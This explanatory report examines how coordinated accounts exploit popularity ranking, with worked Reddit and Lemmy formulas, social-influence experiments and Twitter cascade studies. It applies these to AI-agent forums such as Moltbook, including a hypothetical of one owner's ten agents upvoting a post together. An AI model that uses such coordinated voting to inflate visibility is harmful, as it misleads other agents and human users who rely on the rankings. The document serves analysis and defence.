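# How coordinated groups exploit popularity ranking, and what this means for AI agents that vote, rate and post

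## Popularity ranking, coordinated accounts and platforms where AI agents vote

Popularity ranking orders items by the reactions they have already received. Forums use votes, shops use ratings and software registries use downloads, and many of them also discount older items so that the list keeps changing. Ranking this way is useful because nobody can read everything, and other people's reactions carry some information about what is worth reading. But it also gives an advantage to anyone who can produce many reactions early.

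AI agents are programs driven by a language model that post, vote or buy things with little human direction. Suppose a forum's members are AI agents, and one person owns ten of them. All ten upvote a post within a minute of its appearing, and the ranking formula counts ten approvals even though only one person is behind them. The forum's front page favours new posts with many votes, so the post rises to the top. Over the next few hours, thousands of agents with no connection to the owner fetch the front page and find the post there.

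Each of those upvotes is an *engagement signal*, which is any recorded reaction that a platform counts, such as an upvote, share, comment, rating or download. The owner gained *exposure*, which is how often the platform shows an item to accounts. Exposure doesn't measure whether those accounts react to the item or believe it, so a post can reach every agent on a forum and persuade none of them. On networks where members pass posts on to their own followers, exposure also spreads through a *cascade*, the tree of reshares that grows from one original post. If the ten agents pose as independent, they are *Sybil accounts*, the usual term for many accounts that one party controls but presents as unrelated.

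For a sense of how a feed can combine votes with age, consider the formula in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), which adapts Reddit's ranking to a simulated forum of language-model agents:

$$s = \operatorname{sign}(v)\,\log_{10}(\max(|v|, 1)) + \frac{t - t_0}{800}$$

Here $v$ is likes minus dislikes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed starting date. The first ten net votes add one point to the score, and the next point takes ninety more. Posting 800 seconds later also adds one point, so ten quick upvotes give a post the same score as one with no votes posted 13 minutes and 20 seconds later. The formula counts votes without considering who cast them, so ten votes from one owner's accounts have the same effect as ten votes from strangers.

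### Coordinated, inauthentic and automated

"Bot", "fake account" and "coordinated campaign" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Accounts are coordinated when their actions are unusually similar or synchronised. An account is inauthentic when whoever runs it misrepresents who they are, and automated when software runs it.

Coordination, inauthenticity and automation can each occur alone. Fans who agree to share a singer's new single at noon on Friday, by hand and under their own names, are coordinated but neither inauthentic nor automated. A restaurant owner who writes a glowing review of the restaurant under an invented name is inauthentic, but acts alone and without software. An account that posts the tide tables every morning and is labeled as a bot in its profile is automated, but doesn't deceive anyone.

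The ten agents above are clearly automated and coordinated. Whether they are inauthentic depends on what their profiles disclose. If every profile names the owner and the forum lets one person run ten agents, the post still goes to the top without anyone lying or breaking a rule against fake accounts.

On a platform built for agents, checking whether accounts are automated also stops being a useful way to spot manipulation. Li (2026) points out in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a decade of research on bot detection assumes the task is to tell bots from humans. Where every member is supposed to be a bot, automation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the impostor may well be a human posing as an agent. Looking for coordination still makes sense there, but agents running on the same model under similar instructions might act alike without anyone arranging it.

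### Where AI agents meet engagement signals

The most visible setting is the social network built for agents, and Moltbook, described below, is the largest. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that Moltbook had roughly 2.6 million registered agents in February 2026 and that an earlier network, Chirper.ai, had about 65,000. Imitators came quickly. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists agent counterparts of X, Stack Overflow, 4chan, LinkedIn and Craigslist, among others, and mentions a directory of more than 50 such sites. The list dates from March 2026, and some of the sites may since have closed.

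Agents also see popularity counts when they look for tools. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to do something new. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, report more than 3,000 skills on one marketplace, ClawHub. Listings there show popularity signals, which can conflict. The *Lumos Skill* page, for instance, shows about a thousand downloads but no stars. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, notes that the kind of framework these agents run on gives them lasting access to local files and lets them execute commands on the host computer. An agent that picks a bad skill because it looks popular can therefore do more harm than one that reads a bad forum post.

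Some registries also let agents rate one another, so an agent can check another's record before hiring it. One example is ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Finally, agents use platforms made for people. Chen and colleagues mention in passing that agents already contribute to Stack Overflow and Reddit, but they don't measure how much. On such sites, an agent's vote would count toward the same total as everyone else's.

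### Moltbook

Most of what researchers know about agents voting outside a laboratory comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Agents write posts in topic communities called *submolts*, and other agents comment on the posts and vote them up or down. Votes also count toward the author's *karma*, a running reputation score. Humans may look but are not supposed to take part. The agents mostly run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that users install on their own machines, and they read and vote by sending requests to Moltbook's programming interface rather than by clicking on pages.

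Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and hiring its co-founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to the Associated Press report *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Digital Today reported that, within days, new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents do.

Moltbook is still active, but on a much smaller scale than at its launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected its public data up to 6 October 2026, which included about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once. Roughly half of the comments they stored were bot spam on under 1% of posts. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than a factor of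 ten. About 10,000 new posts still appear each day, but only a few dozen new agents become active. An audience of thousands, as in the opening example, is therefore still plausible, but an audience of hundreds of thousands is not, regardless of how many agents the site's counter shows as registered.

An agent that asks Moltbook for posts can choose how to sort them. A copy of the site's instructions to agents, hosted by LM Studio, lists hot, new, top and rising as the options. "New" is chronological, so votes don't affect it. The site's feeds can also rank posts by score. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 53.9% of posts never receive an upvote, so a few votes can raise a post considerably in that ranking. Posts can also gain prominence without votes. Zhang and colleagues note that the owners and moderators of a submolt can pin or feature a post. De Marzo and colleagues treat five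 default communities separately in part of their analysis, because every new agent joins them and their visibility differs from that of other communities.

### How far Moltbook's agents act on their own

A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes an OpenClaw agent at intervals, typically every four hours or more by Li's account. The agent reads a short file of background tasks, fetches a feed, perhaps posts or votes on Moltbook, and goes dormant again. An agent that wakes briefly once every four hours has about a 1 in 240 chance of waking in any particular minute. If ten agents with one owner all vote in a post's first minute, as in the opening example, somebody has almost certainly prompted them or coordinated their schedules.

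The owner also shapes what the agent does when it runs, through plain text files that set its personality, its background tasks and what it carries over between sessions. These files can be restrictive. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a rule set that instructs an agent to avoid controversial positions, to prefer commenting over starting threads and not to act when in doubt. But none of the standard files has to state what content the agent likes, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes, so the underlying model may often decide what to upvote. 10a Labs calls the result "delegated agency", in which a human writes the instructions and software carries them out in situations the human never sees.

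In Moltbook's first weeks, nobody could be sure that an account belonged to an AI agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A person could register millions more with a simple loop, or post as an "agent" with one ordinary web request. Moltbook has since added a puzzle that an agent may have to solve before its post appears, but according to 10a Labs, people can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model. Most registered accounts have never posted or commented, so the average of 88 reflects how easy accounts were to create and doesn't show that the typical active owner ran many agents.

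Li tried to estimate from timing how much of the activity was autonomous. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a human who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced, with the remaining 29.9% in between. As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which every owner had to reconnect their agents manually. Irregular posters came back first, making up 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours.

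Returning first after the shutdown shows that an account's owner was paying attention, but not that the owner dictated the posts. Li's other indicators, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's X account, had no significant association with the timing indicator. Li takes this to mean that the indicators capture different kinds of human involvement, but it also means that the validation depends almost entirely on the shutdown.

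*Autoreflection* (2026) raises a more direct objection. Agents post irregularly for many reasons that involve no human author. A mention by another agent may trigger a reply, a rate limit may force a retry, the owner may close the laptop or run out of paid usage, or the agent may wake up and decide not to post. On this view, irregularity is only weak evidence of a human, though round-the-clock regularity is strong evidence of automation. The 54.8% is then best read as the share of agents whose timing a human might have influenced. The 15.3% also has a problem, because timing can at best reveal who triggered a post, not whose idea it was. An owner can, for example, order an agent to advertise a product on a perfectly even schedule.

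Less formal evidence on how much humans direct the agents is mixed. *Best Of Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that its author asked a personal copy of the model Claude to take part and that the agent's comments resembled all the others. This suggests that such posts don't need a human ghostwriter, though it is only one agent and it joined because its owner asked it to. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53. All the interviewees had set up their agents personally and given them guidance or source material, and owners of the more original agents tended to revise that material when the output became repetitive. These owners had traceable accounts and steadily active agents, so they are probably more involved than most. De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify the agents'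 autonomy, but argue that the volume of activity makes it implausible that humans control each interaction. It does seem implausible that humans type every post, but they could still be using scripts.

### Moving the ranking and moving the audience

The rest of the subject depends on whether a small coordinated group of agents can move the ranking, and whether *ordinary accounts* then follow. Ordinary accounts are all those outside the group, and they are the audience it tries to reach. Following could mean upvoting the post, replying to it, installing the skill it recommends or repeating its claim to a human user. One reason to expect this is *social proof*, the influence that a visible count of other people's approval has on someone's own choice.

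The ten agents may be able to lift their post to the top without attracting votes from anyone else. If nobody else votes for it, newer posts soon push it down, and the owner gets an hour or so of exposure. If others do, their votes keep the post up and bring in more readers, and the effect grows well beyond the original ten votes. It is unclear which outcome to expect from AI agents. Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook largely ignore community feedback, while De Marzo and colleagues point to controlled studies in which agents side with the majority. Agents may also not be looking at the top-ranked posts. In Li and colleagues' data, 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts rather than through mentions, direct messages or trending content.

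Doubt about whether Moltbook's agents are autonomous matters much more for the second question, whether the audience follows the votes, than for the first, whether votes can move the ranking. A formula that adds up votes gives the same result whether a language model, a script or a human cast them, so evidence from Moltbook about moving the ranking holds up even if humans control many of its agents. The second question is about how language models respond to a vote count, and an account with a human behind it is poor evidence for that.

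## How a ranking turns a few early votes into lasting visibility

On a site that ranks by votes, an upvote raises a post's score and the number displayed beside it. The higher score can move the post up the page, where more people see it. Some of those people upvote it too, which raises the score again. As this repeats, a post that gets a few early votes can end up far ahead of an equally good post that didn't.

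A post's position affects whether readers notice it. Through social proof, the displayed vote count also affects what they think of it once they have noticed it. A site that ranks by votes but hides the counts has only the position effect, and a chronological page that displays counts has only social proof.

### What ten votes were worth on Reddit

Reddit used to publish the formula behind its "hot" ranking. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, simplifies it as follows for a post with more upvotes than downvotes:

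$$f = \log_{10}(U - D) + \frac{A - B}{45000}$$

Here $U$ and $D$ are the post's upvotes and downvotes, $A$ is the time of posting in seconds, and $B$ is a fixed starting date. The simulated forum described earlier used the same formula with a divisor of 800, so posts there aged about 56 times faster.

On Reddit, as on that forum, going from one net vote to ten added one point to a post's score. Being 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) newer added the same amount, so a post from 8:00 a.m. with ten net votes tied with a post from 8:30 p.m. with one. mitodl's *Sorting*, written by developers who worked with Reddit's code, gives the same interval.

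| Net votes | Head start over a post with one net vote |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 46 min |
| 5 | 8 h 44 min |
| 10 | 12 h 30 min |
| 20 | 16 h 16 min |
| 100 | 25 h |
| 1,000 | 37 h 30 min |

The second vote is worth almost four hours, the eleventh about half an hour and the hundred-and-first about three minutes. The logarithm keeps very popular posts from staying up forever, but it also makes the first few votes, which a small group can supply, the most valuable.

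Scores under this formula don't fall with age. Miller explains that old posts sink because new ones arrive with higher scores. A vote therefore adds the same amount whenever someone casts it, but an early vote keeps the post near the top for longer. A post that collects ten votes in its first minute stays ahead of brand-new posts with one vote for nearly 12.5 hours. If it takes ten hours to collect them, only two and a half of those hours remain.

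After that, the post needs votes from ordinary accounts. Going from ten votes to a hundred over 12.5 hours takes about seven new votes an hour. If, say, one viewer in a hundred upvotes, the post needs about 720 views an hour. A busy front page can provide that many, but a quiet community probably can't.

The formula uses only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a post with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes scores the same as one with ten upvotes and none. Miller considered this a flaw and proposed using the share of votes that are positive instead. Under that version, ten unopposed upvotes rather than one would be worth about an hour and three quarters.

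Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, discounts age differently. Its formula, documented in *about ranking* (2019), also takes a logarithm of the votes but divides it by a power of the post's age. With the default settings given there, after about 49 minutes a post with ten net votes has the same score as a brand-new post with one vote. The same ten votes can therefore offset half a day of age or less than an hour, depending on the formula.

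The Reddit figures, including the 12.5 hours, describe an older version of Reddit and any site that copied its formula unchanged. Reddit stopped updating its public code in September 2017, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Reddit Closing Doors to Open Source* (2017). Slashdot's *Reddit's Main Code Is No Longer Open Source* quotes the company's announcement, which acknowledged that its internal versions had already been drifting from the public one.

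### The loop on a more recent Reddit

Reddit's current ranking rules are proprietary, but outsiders can observe their effects. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied r/popular, a feed that draws on most of the site's communities and shows everyone the same order. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts.

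To get closer to cause and effect, they grouped posts that seemed about equally likely to receive a burst of comments, based on age, title, rank and earlier comments, and compared those that did with those that didn't. Posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had 10.6% higher odds of moving up by the next snapshot and 11.6% lower odds of moving down. They used the same method to test the reverse effect, and found that posts that had just climbed at least one place went on to receive comments at an 8% higher rate, or about 10% higher after a climb of five or more places.

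These seemingly small effects could add up, because each covers only a two-minute step and the average post stayed in the top 100 for about six hours. However, the matching didn't account for votes. A post that suddenly attracts upvotes will usually attract comments too, so some of the effect that Chan and colleagues attribute to comments may come from votes. A breaking news story could also drive comments, votes and rank at once.

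Recent activity seems to matter more on r/popular than total score. In a separate regression, doubling a post's recent votes was associated with 161% higher odds of staying in the top 50 until the next snapshot, while doubling its total score was associated with 48% lower odds. Chan and colleagues suspect that factors missing from their model explain the odd result for total score, so it is weak evidence. If it is even roughly right, though, ten quick votes no longer keep a post up for half a day, and the post stays up only if other people keep responding.

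### Separating position from social proof

Nobody can rerun a live site's history to see whether a popular post would have succeeded anyway. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by running several copies of the same music market in parallel. Their 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

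The study, often called Music Lab, had two versions. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a randomly arranged grid, so other people's downloads could affect choices only through social proof. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which added the effect of position. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among participants who saw no counts, and a song's success varied more from world to world than chance would explain. Both effects were larger in the ranked version, but the increase can't be attributed to position alone because the layout also changed.

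Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see any counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

A later experiment shows how much a story's popularity can depend on the first few people. For *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues recruited 1,621 unpaid volunteers through Google ads. Each volunteer picked one of ten science stories, read it and chose whether to recommend it. The researchers tested several ranking rules, each on four separate groups of about 100 people. One rule listed the stories by number of recommendations and showed each story's popularity with a bar. Under this rule, a different story won in each group, and the winner received half of all recommendations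 on average. When the stories appeared in random order without bars, the leading story received 19%.

In two of the four popularity-ranked worlds, the first story that anyone recommended won. Both winners were among the weaker stories, judging by the share of readers who recommended them across all the worlds. In the other two, the winning story had come second among the first five users. But each world had only about 30 to 50 recommendations, so a single early one had far more influence than it would on a large forum.

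Hogg and Lerman (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tried to measure how much each channel contributes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 12 cents each to look through 100 science stories and vote for the ones they found interesting. Some workers saw the stories in a random order with no vote counts. From their votes, the researchers estimated a simple model:

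$$\rho(s, p) = r_s \, v_p$$

The chance that someone votes for a story is the chance that they look at its position in the list, multiplied by the chance that they vote for it once they have seen it. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle.

Hogg and Lerman used the model to predict how many votes each story would get without visible counts, then compared those predictions with the votes from workers who saw the counts. They divided the range of counts into quarters. Relative to the predictions, stories in the top quarter received about twice as many votes as stories in the bottom quarter. The equivalent ratio was about 3 for the story's appeal and about 4 for its position. They concluded that social signals matter about half as much as position or content. The factor of two is rough because the top quarter covers only 165 of the roughly 81,000 times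 a worker was shown a story.

With human readers, being at the top probably helps a post more than the vote count shown beside it. An AI agent that reads a whole page of posts in one request might respond to position quite differently.

The two experiments with science stories gave conflicting results on whether vote counts change people's opinion of something they have read. Hogg and Lerman found that workers voted for 50% of the stories they opened without vote counts and 66% with them. The rate rose for most individual stories, so the increase wasn't just due to workers opening better stories. Abeliuk and colleagues found no detectable change in how often readers recommended a story, regardless of its position or the ranking rule used. They concluded that rankings and counts mainly affect which stories people open.

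The null result is fairly weak evidence, since 1,621 readers spread over ten stories and ten positions leaves about 16 readers for each combination. The tasks also differed. The Mechanical Turk site prompted workers to recommend five stories if they tried to finish too soon. People who need to find five stories quickly may rely more on other people's votes than someone who has just read one article and faces a yes-or-no choice.

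The experiments above all used genuine counts, but Salganik and Watts (2008) used false ones in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They inverted the songs' true popularity in an online music market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the inversion didn't hold for the market as a whole. Of these experiments, this is the closest to what a coordinated group does, because the researchers chose which songs would look popular. But they could rewrite the entire chart at once, which ten accounts can't do. Hogg and Lerman cite a randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) as further evidence of "irrational herding", in which social influence amplifies small differences between people's responses.

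### What a near-perfect correlation means

People bring their own tastes to any experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the loop comes from the ranking rule alone. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) removed taste from a simulation of 1,000 social network users over 60 days. The users were simple programs, not language models, and they chose at random which of the ten posts in their feed to react to or comment on. A post could appear in feeds for 72 hours. The researchers varied the rule that selected the ten posts.

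One study compared the number of reactions each post had received by a given age with how often feeds showed it after that age. Under popularity ranking, the rank correlation between the two reached 0.98 by the time posts were ten hours old and stayed close to 1 from about 20 hours. Under collaborative filtering, which recommends posts liked by users with similar likes, it stayed below 0.02. Another feed reserved 60% of its places for accounts the user followed, and ranked posts by popularity separately within those places and the rest. Its correlation levelled off at about 0.51.

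Since the users reacted at random, no post was better than any other. The 0.98 therefore can't come from good posts attracting both early reactions and later exposure, as it always could on a real site. The researchers also changed only the ranking rule, so the rule caused the difference between 0.98 and almost zero.

The 0.98 correlation in the simulation doesn't show how much effect an early vote has. Users could react only to posts already in their feeds, so early reactions were partly a result of early exposure. Fewer than 2% of posts received any recommendations under popularity ranking, so nearly all posts must have tied at or near zero on both measures. The correlation probably reflects mostly that the few posts in the feed at hour ten were still there later. Morini and colleagues didn't test what ten planted votes achieve, which would require adding ten votes to randomly chosen posts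 and comparing them with the rest.

How posts entered the feed suggests why planted votes could be effective. A new post with no reactions could appear only when posts with reactions didn't fill all ten places, and the newest such post went first. Accounts that could react to a post before a feed showed it, as the ten agents can, would put it ahead of every post without reactions.

The collaborative filtering result is also limited, because random reactions contain no shared tastes or lasting favourites for the algorithm to pick up. Morini and colleagues note that earlier studies using more realistic data found that collaborative filtering amplifies popular items. They present their own result as a controlled comparison of rules, and it isn't evidence that recommenders on real platforms can withstand coordinated votes.

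### When early votes matter less

Real rankings are less arbitrary than those in a simulation where posts don't differ in quality. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) used voting data over time to estimate how many votes articles on Reddit and Hacker News would have received if each had been shown, without bias, to the same number of users. Popularity on both sites reflected this measure of quality more closely than expected. A site could fit this overall pattern well even if a few posts a day owed their place to a coordinated group.

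Whether popularity ranking helps good items also depends on how far down the list people look. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) models a market of 1,000 items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At each step, someone picks an item, going by popularity with probability $\beta$ and otherwise by quality. When they go by popularity, their chance of picking the item at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, so the larger $\alpha$ is, the less people look beyond the top of the list. The top item gets about 13% of the popularity-based picks at $\alpha = 1$ and about 83% at $\alpha = 3$.

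The average quality of people's picks is 2/3 if they go only by quality and 1/2, the same as picking at random, if they go only by popularity. When they use both, the result depends on $\alpha$, which sets how far down the ranking they look. Around $\alpha = 1$, some reliance on popularity improves the average, and the best value of $\beta$, the weight on popularity, is about 0.3. If people explore widely, popularity just adds noise, and if they look only at the top few items, the market settles too soon on whatever happened to be ahead.

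Ciampaglia and colleagues didn't include manipulators in their model. But planted votes would work much like a lucky start, so they would presumably do the most damage where readers rarely look past the first few items. In the model, though, the popularity ranking stayed reasonably close to the quality ranking unless people relied almost entirely on popularity.

Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016), in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, make a stronger case that early advantages fade. In their model, people keep buying products. With probability $\alpha$, which here means the tendency to copy others, a buyer picks a random contact and copies one of that contact's past purchases. Otherwise the buyer follows personal taste. The authors proved that under broad conditions the market settles into a predictable state. In the simplest version of the model,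 it satisfies

$$x_u = (1 - \alpha)\, b_u + \alpha\, \bar{x}_u$$

where $x_u$ is the share of buyer $u$'s purchases that go to a given product, $b_u$ is the share that $u$'s own taste would give it and $\bar{x}_u$ is the average share among $u$'s contacts. Early sales don't appear anywhere in the equation. A seller could buy up a thousand copies at the start and the effect would eventually disappear, because people keep following their own taste part of the time.

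The market can take a very long time to approach its final state, however. Bressan and colleagues show that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{\alpha - 1}$, up to a constant, where $t$ is the number of purchases. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes about 18 times as many purchases when $\alpha = 0.2$, and ten billion times as many when $\alpha = 0.9$. On a forum where a post has only a few hours to be seen, an early advantage may well last that whole time.

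Bressan and colleagues also ran the model on six real social networks, the largest a Twitter graph with more than 41 million users. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, which they considered generous to the recommender, the product's overall market share changed by no more than 0.2%. Some users had as much influence as 80 average ones, but that was still a tiny part of the whole network. The researchers attribute the small effect to social ties, since people copy their own contacts and no celebrity reaches everyone.

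Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the model's copying rule is also unusually mild. A product with twice the sales gets copied only twice as often. Under that rule, the model's formula implies no distortion even when everyone copies from everyone. Under a second rule, which favours popular products more than proportionally, the leading product could gain a lot of market share, though it gained less on the real social networks than when everyone copied from everyone. A ranked page is more like this second rule, since the top position can get several times the attention of the middle even when the vote totals are close.

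In a final test, Bressan and colleagues added a "media tycoon", a single account that influences every user and always recommends the same product. The product's market share rose by between 5% and 50%, depending on the network and on people's initial tastes. A front page that shows everyone the same posts in the same order is more like that account than a circle of friends. Social ties may therefore limit the effect of coordinated votes in a feed of followed accounts, but they offer little protection on a forum's "hot" page.

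## What coordinated accounts achieve in cascades on human social networks

On Twitter (now X), people pass posts on to their own followers, so a coordinated group needs its retweets to reach people who will retweet in turn. Unlike a forum vote, a retweet's effect depends on who follows the account, and one from an account with no followers reaches almost nobody.

The most detailed measurements of what coordinated groups achieve come from the 2019 UK general election. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) rebuilt 49,331 retweet cascades from the month before the vote. They labelled 1,192 of the 205,277 accounts that retweeted as coordinated and compared them with the rest.

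### Who counted as coordinated

The data and the scoring method come from *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users and focused on "superspreaders", the 10,782 users who retweeted most. They represented each superspreader by the tweets it had retweeted, giving more weight to tweets that few others had shared. Two accounts that share the same twenty obscure tweets are more likely to be working together than two that both retweet a party leader's most popular tweet.

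The similarity score for a pair of accounts runs from 0, if they share no retweets, to 1, if their weighted lists match exactly. Cinelli and colleagues ranked the links between accounts by this score, kept the top 1%, and labelled the accounts at either end of those links as coordinated.

The score measures similarity, not deceit. Nizzoli and colleagues used it to identify groups that were mostly supporters of the main parties, tactical voters and activists. Some of the most tightly coordinated accounts were campaigning over state pensions for women born in the 1950s, or against a tax charge on disguised pay. Coordination was almost uncorrelated with automation. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) also found communities that matched the parties and protest groups of the time. Many of the 1,192 accounts in Cinelli and colleagues' study probably belonged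 to enthusiastic people tweeting as themselves, although the study's title includes the word "inauthentic".

The number of coordinated accounts also depends on the cut-off. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) used the same election data but counted every superspreader with an above-median coordination score, which gave 5,438 accounts. Those accounts received more replies, quotes and retweets than others.

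### Rebuilding the cascades

Twitter's data link every retweet to the original author, even if the retweeter saw the tweet through someone else. Cinelli and colleagues therefore had to infer who passed it to whom. Of the accounts a retweeter followed, they credited the one that had most recently posted or retweeted the tweet. If a retweeter followed nobody who had shared it, the researchers left the retweeter unconnected and assumed they had found the tweet through search or the trending list.

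Nobody outside the platform can check such guesses, and different guesses give very different trees. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt 28,062 Twitter cascades repeatedly under various assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, the overlap between two versions averaged below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (identical links). The paper also notes that people see many posts from accounts they don't follow, which a rule based on following can't capture.

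### Earlier, but not clearly more influential

Cinelli and colleagues compared the two groups on three measures. A tweet's author is at level 0, anyone who retweets the author directly is at level 1, and so on.

| Average per retweeting account | Coordinated | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Level in the cascade | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Delay after the original tweet | 259 minutes | 354 minutes |
| Retweets credited directly to the account | 0.61 | 0.53 |

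The first two differences are much larger than the sampling error, but the third isn't. Cinelli and colleagues estimated the averages from 50,000 random resamples of their data. Across those resamples, the standard deviation was 0.12 for the average of 0.61 and 0.04 for the average of 0.53, so the gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. They report it as statistically significant, but their test compared the resampled averages with each other, and with 50,000 resamples even a trivial difference would pass. Most of the gap comes from a few coordinated accounts with many direct retweets.

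The findings on level and delay also partly overlap, because an account that retweets early has few earlier retweeters to be placed beneath, so the rebuilding rule tends to put it near the author. The delay is more reliable because it comes directly from the timestamps. However, the average delay of 259 minutes, over four hours, is much slower than ten accounts voting in a post's first minute.

It isn't clear that coordination explains the shorter delay, either. The coordinated accounts came from the heaviest retweeters in the dataset. There were only 10,782 superspreaders, so at least 94% of the 205,277 retweeters weren't superspreaders, although Cinelli and colleagues describe all the accounts they studied that way. People who retweet constantly probably see new tweets sooner than people who check Twitter once a day. A fairer test would compare coordinated accounts with equally active accounts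 that weren't coordinated.

### Why coordinated accounts appeared mostly in small cascades

Cinelli and colleagues found that coordinated accounts made up a larger share of the accounts in small cascades than in large ones. When they randomly shuffled which accounts were labelled as coordinated, the shares fell and the pattern changed. They suggest that coordinated accounts help a tweet start to spread, while the later growth of large cascades comes from other accounts.

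Two features of the design would produce much of this pattern even if the coordinated accounts had no strategy. First, the researchers kept only tweets that at least one coordinated account had retweeted. A cascade with an author and one retweeter is then automatically 50% coordinated, while a cascade of 1,000 accounts can be 0.1% coordinated. Second, the similarity score gives extra weight to tweets with few retweets, so accounts that share obscure tweets are more likely to be labeled coordinated. Shuffling the labels between cascades removes both effects, so a difference between the real and shuffled data doesn't show that anyone chose small cascades on purpose.

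A bigger problem is that the selection of tweets left no cascades without coordinated accounts for comparison. The study can describe where these accounts sat in a cascade, but it can't show whether they made it larger than it would have been without them.

### The two infectivity ratios

To measure how much of a cascade depends on coordinated accounts, Cinelli and colleagues introduced two ratios. The *coordinated accounts infectivity ratio*, $C_{IR}$, is the share of accounts in the cascade that sit somewhere below a coordinated account. The *coordinated to non-coordinated accounts infectivity ratio*, $CtNC_{IR}$, is the same share calculated for ordinary accounts only:

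$$C_{IR} = \frac{\text{accounts below a coordinated account}}{s - 1}$$

$$CtNC_{IR} = \frac{\text{ordinary accounts below a coordinated account}}{s - s_c - 1}$$

Here $s$ is the number of accounts in the cascade and $s_c$ is the number of coordinated ones. Subtracting 1 leaves out the author.

Suppose A writes a tweet and nine accounts retweet it, three of them coordinated (marked with an asterisk):

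```
A
├── B*
│   ├── E*
│   │   └── H
│   ├── F
│   └── G
├── C
│   └── I*
│       └── J
└── D
```

The calculation starts with the coordinated account nearest the author, which is B. Four accounts are below B (E, F, G and H), and three of those are ordinary. The whole branch, including B, then comes off the tree so that nobody gets counted twice. The next coordinated account is I, with one ordinary account, J, below it. The totals are five accounts, four of them ordinary, so

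$$C_{IR} = \frac{5}{10 - 1} \approx 0.56, \qquad CtNC_{IR} = \frac{4}{10 - 3 - 1} \approx 0.67$$

The two ratios can differ a lot. In one real cascade of 20 accounts, 16 of them coordinated, $C_{IR}$ was 0.37 and $CtNC_{IR}$ was 0, because the coordinated accounts retweeted each other and no ordinary account retweeted them. In another cascade of 911 accounts, 108 of them coordinated, both ratios were 0.82.

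The ratios varied widely across the whole dataset, regardless of cascade size. Cinelli and colleagues concluded that coordinated accounts didn't seem to have an effective placement strategy, and that removing them wouldn't reliably make a cascade collapse.

Even the high ratios probably overstate what would be lost without the coordinated accounts, because they are calculated as if everyone below such an account would otherwise have missed the tweet. In the example, H might also follow G, or might have seen A's tweet an hour later.

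### What levels off at half the cascade

The study's best-known result concerns links between coordinated and ordinary accounts. As coordinated accounts made up more of a cascade, the share of these mixed links rose and then levelled off at around 50%. Cinelli and colleagues fitted the curve

$$y = 0.578\,(1 - e^{-3.1x})$$

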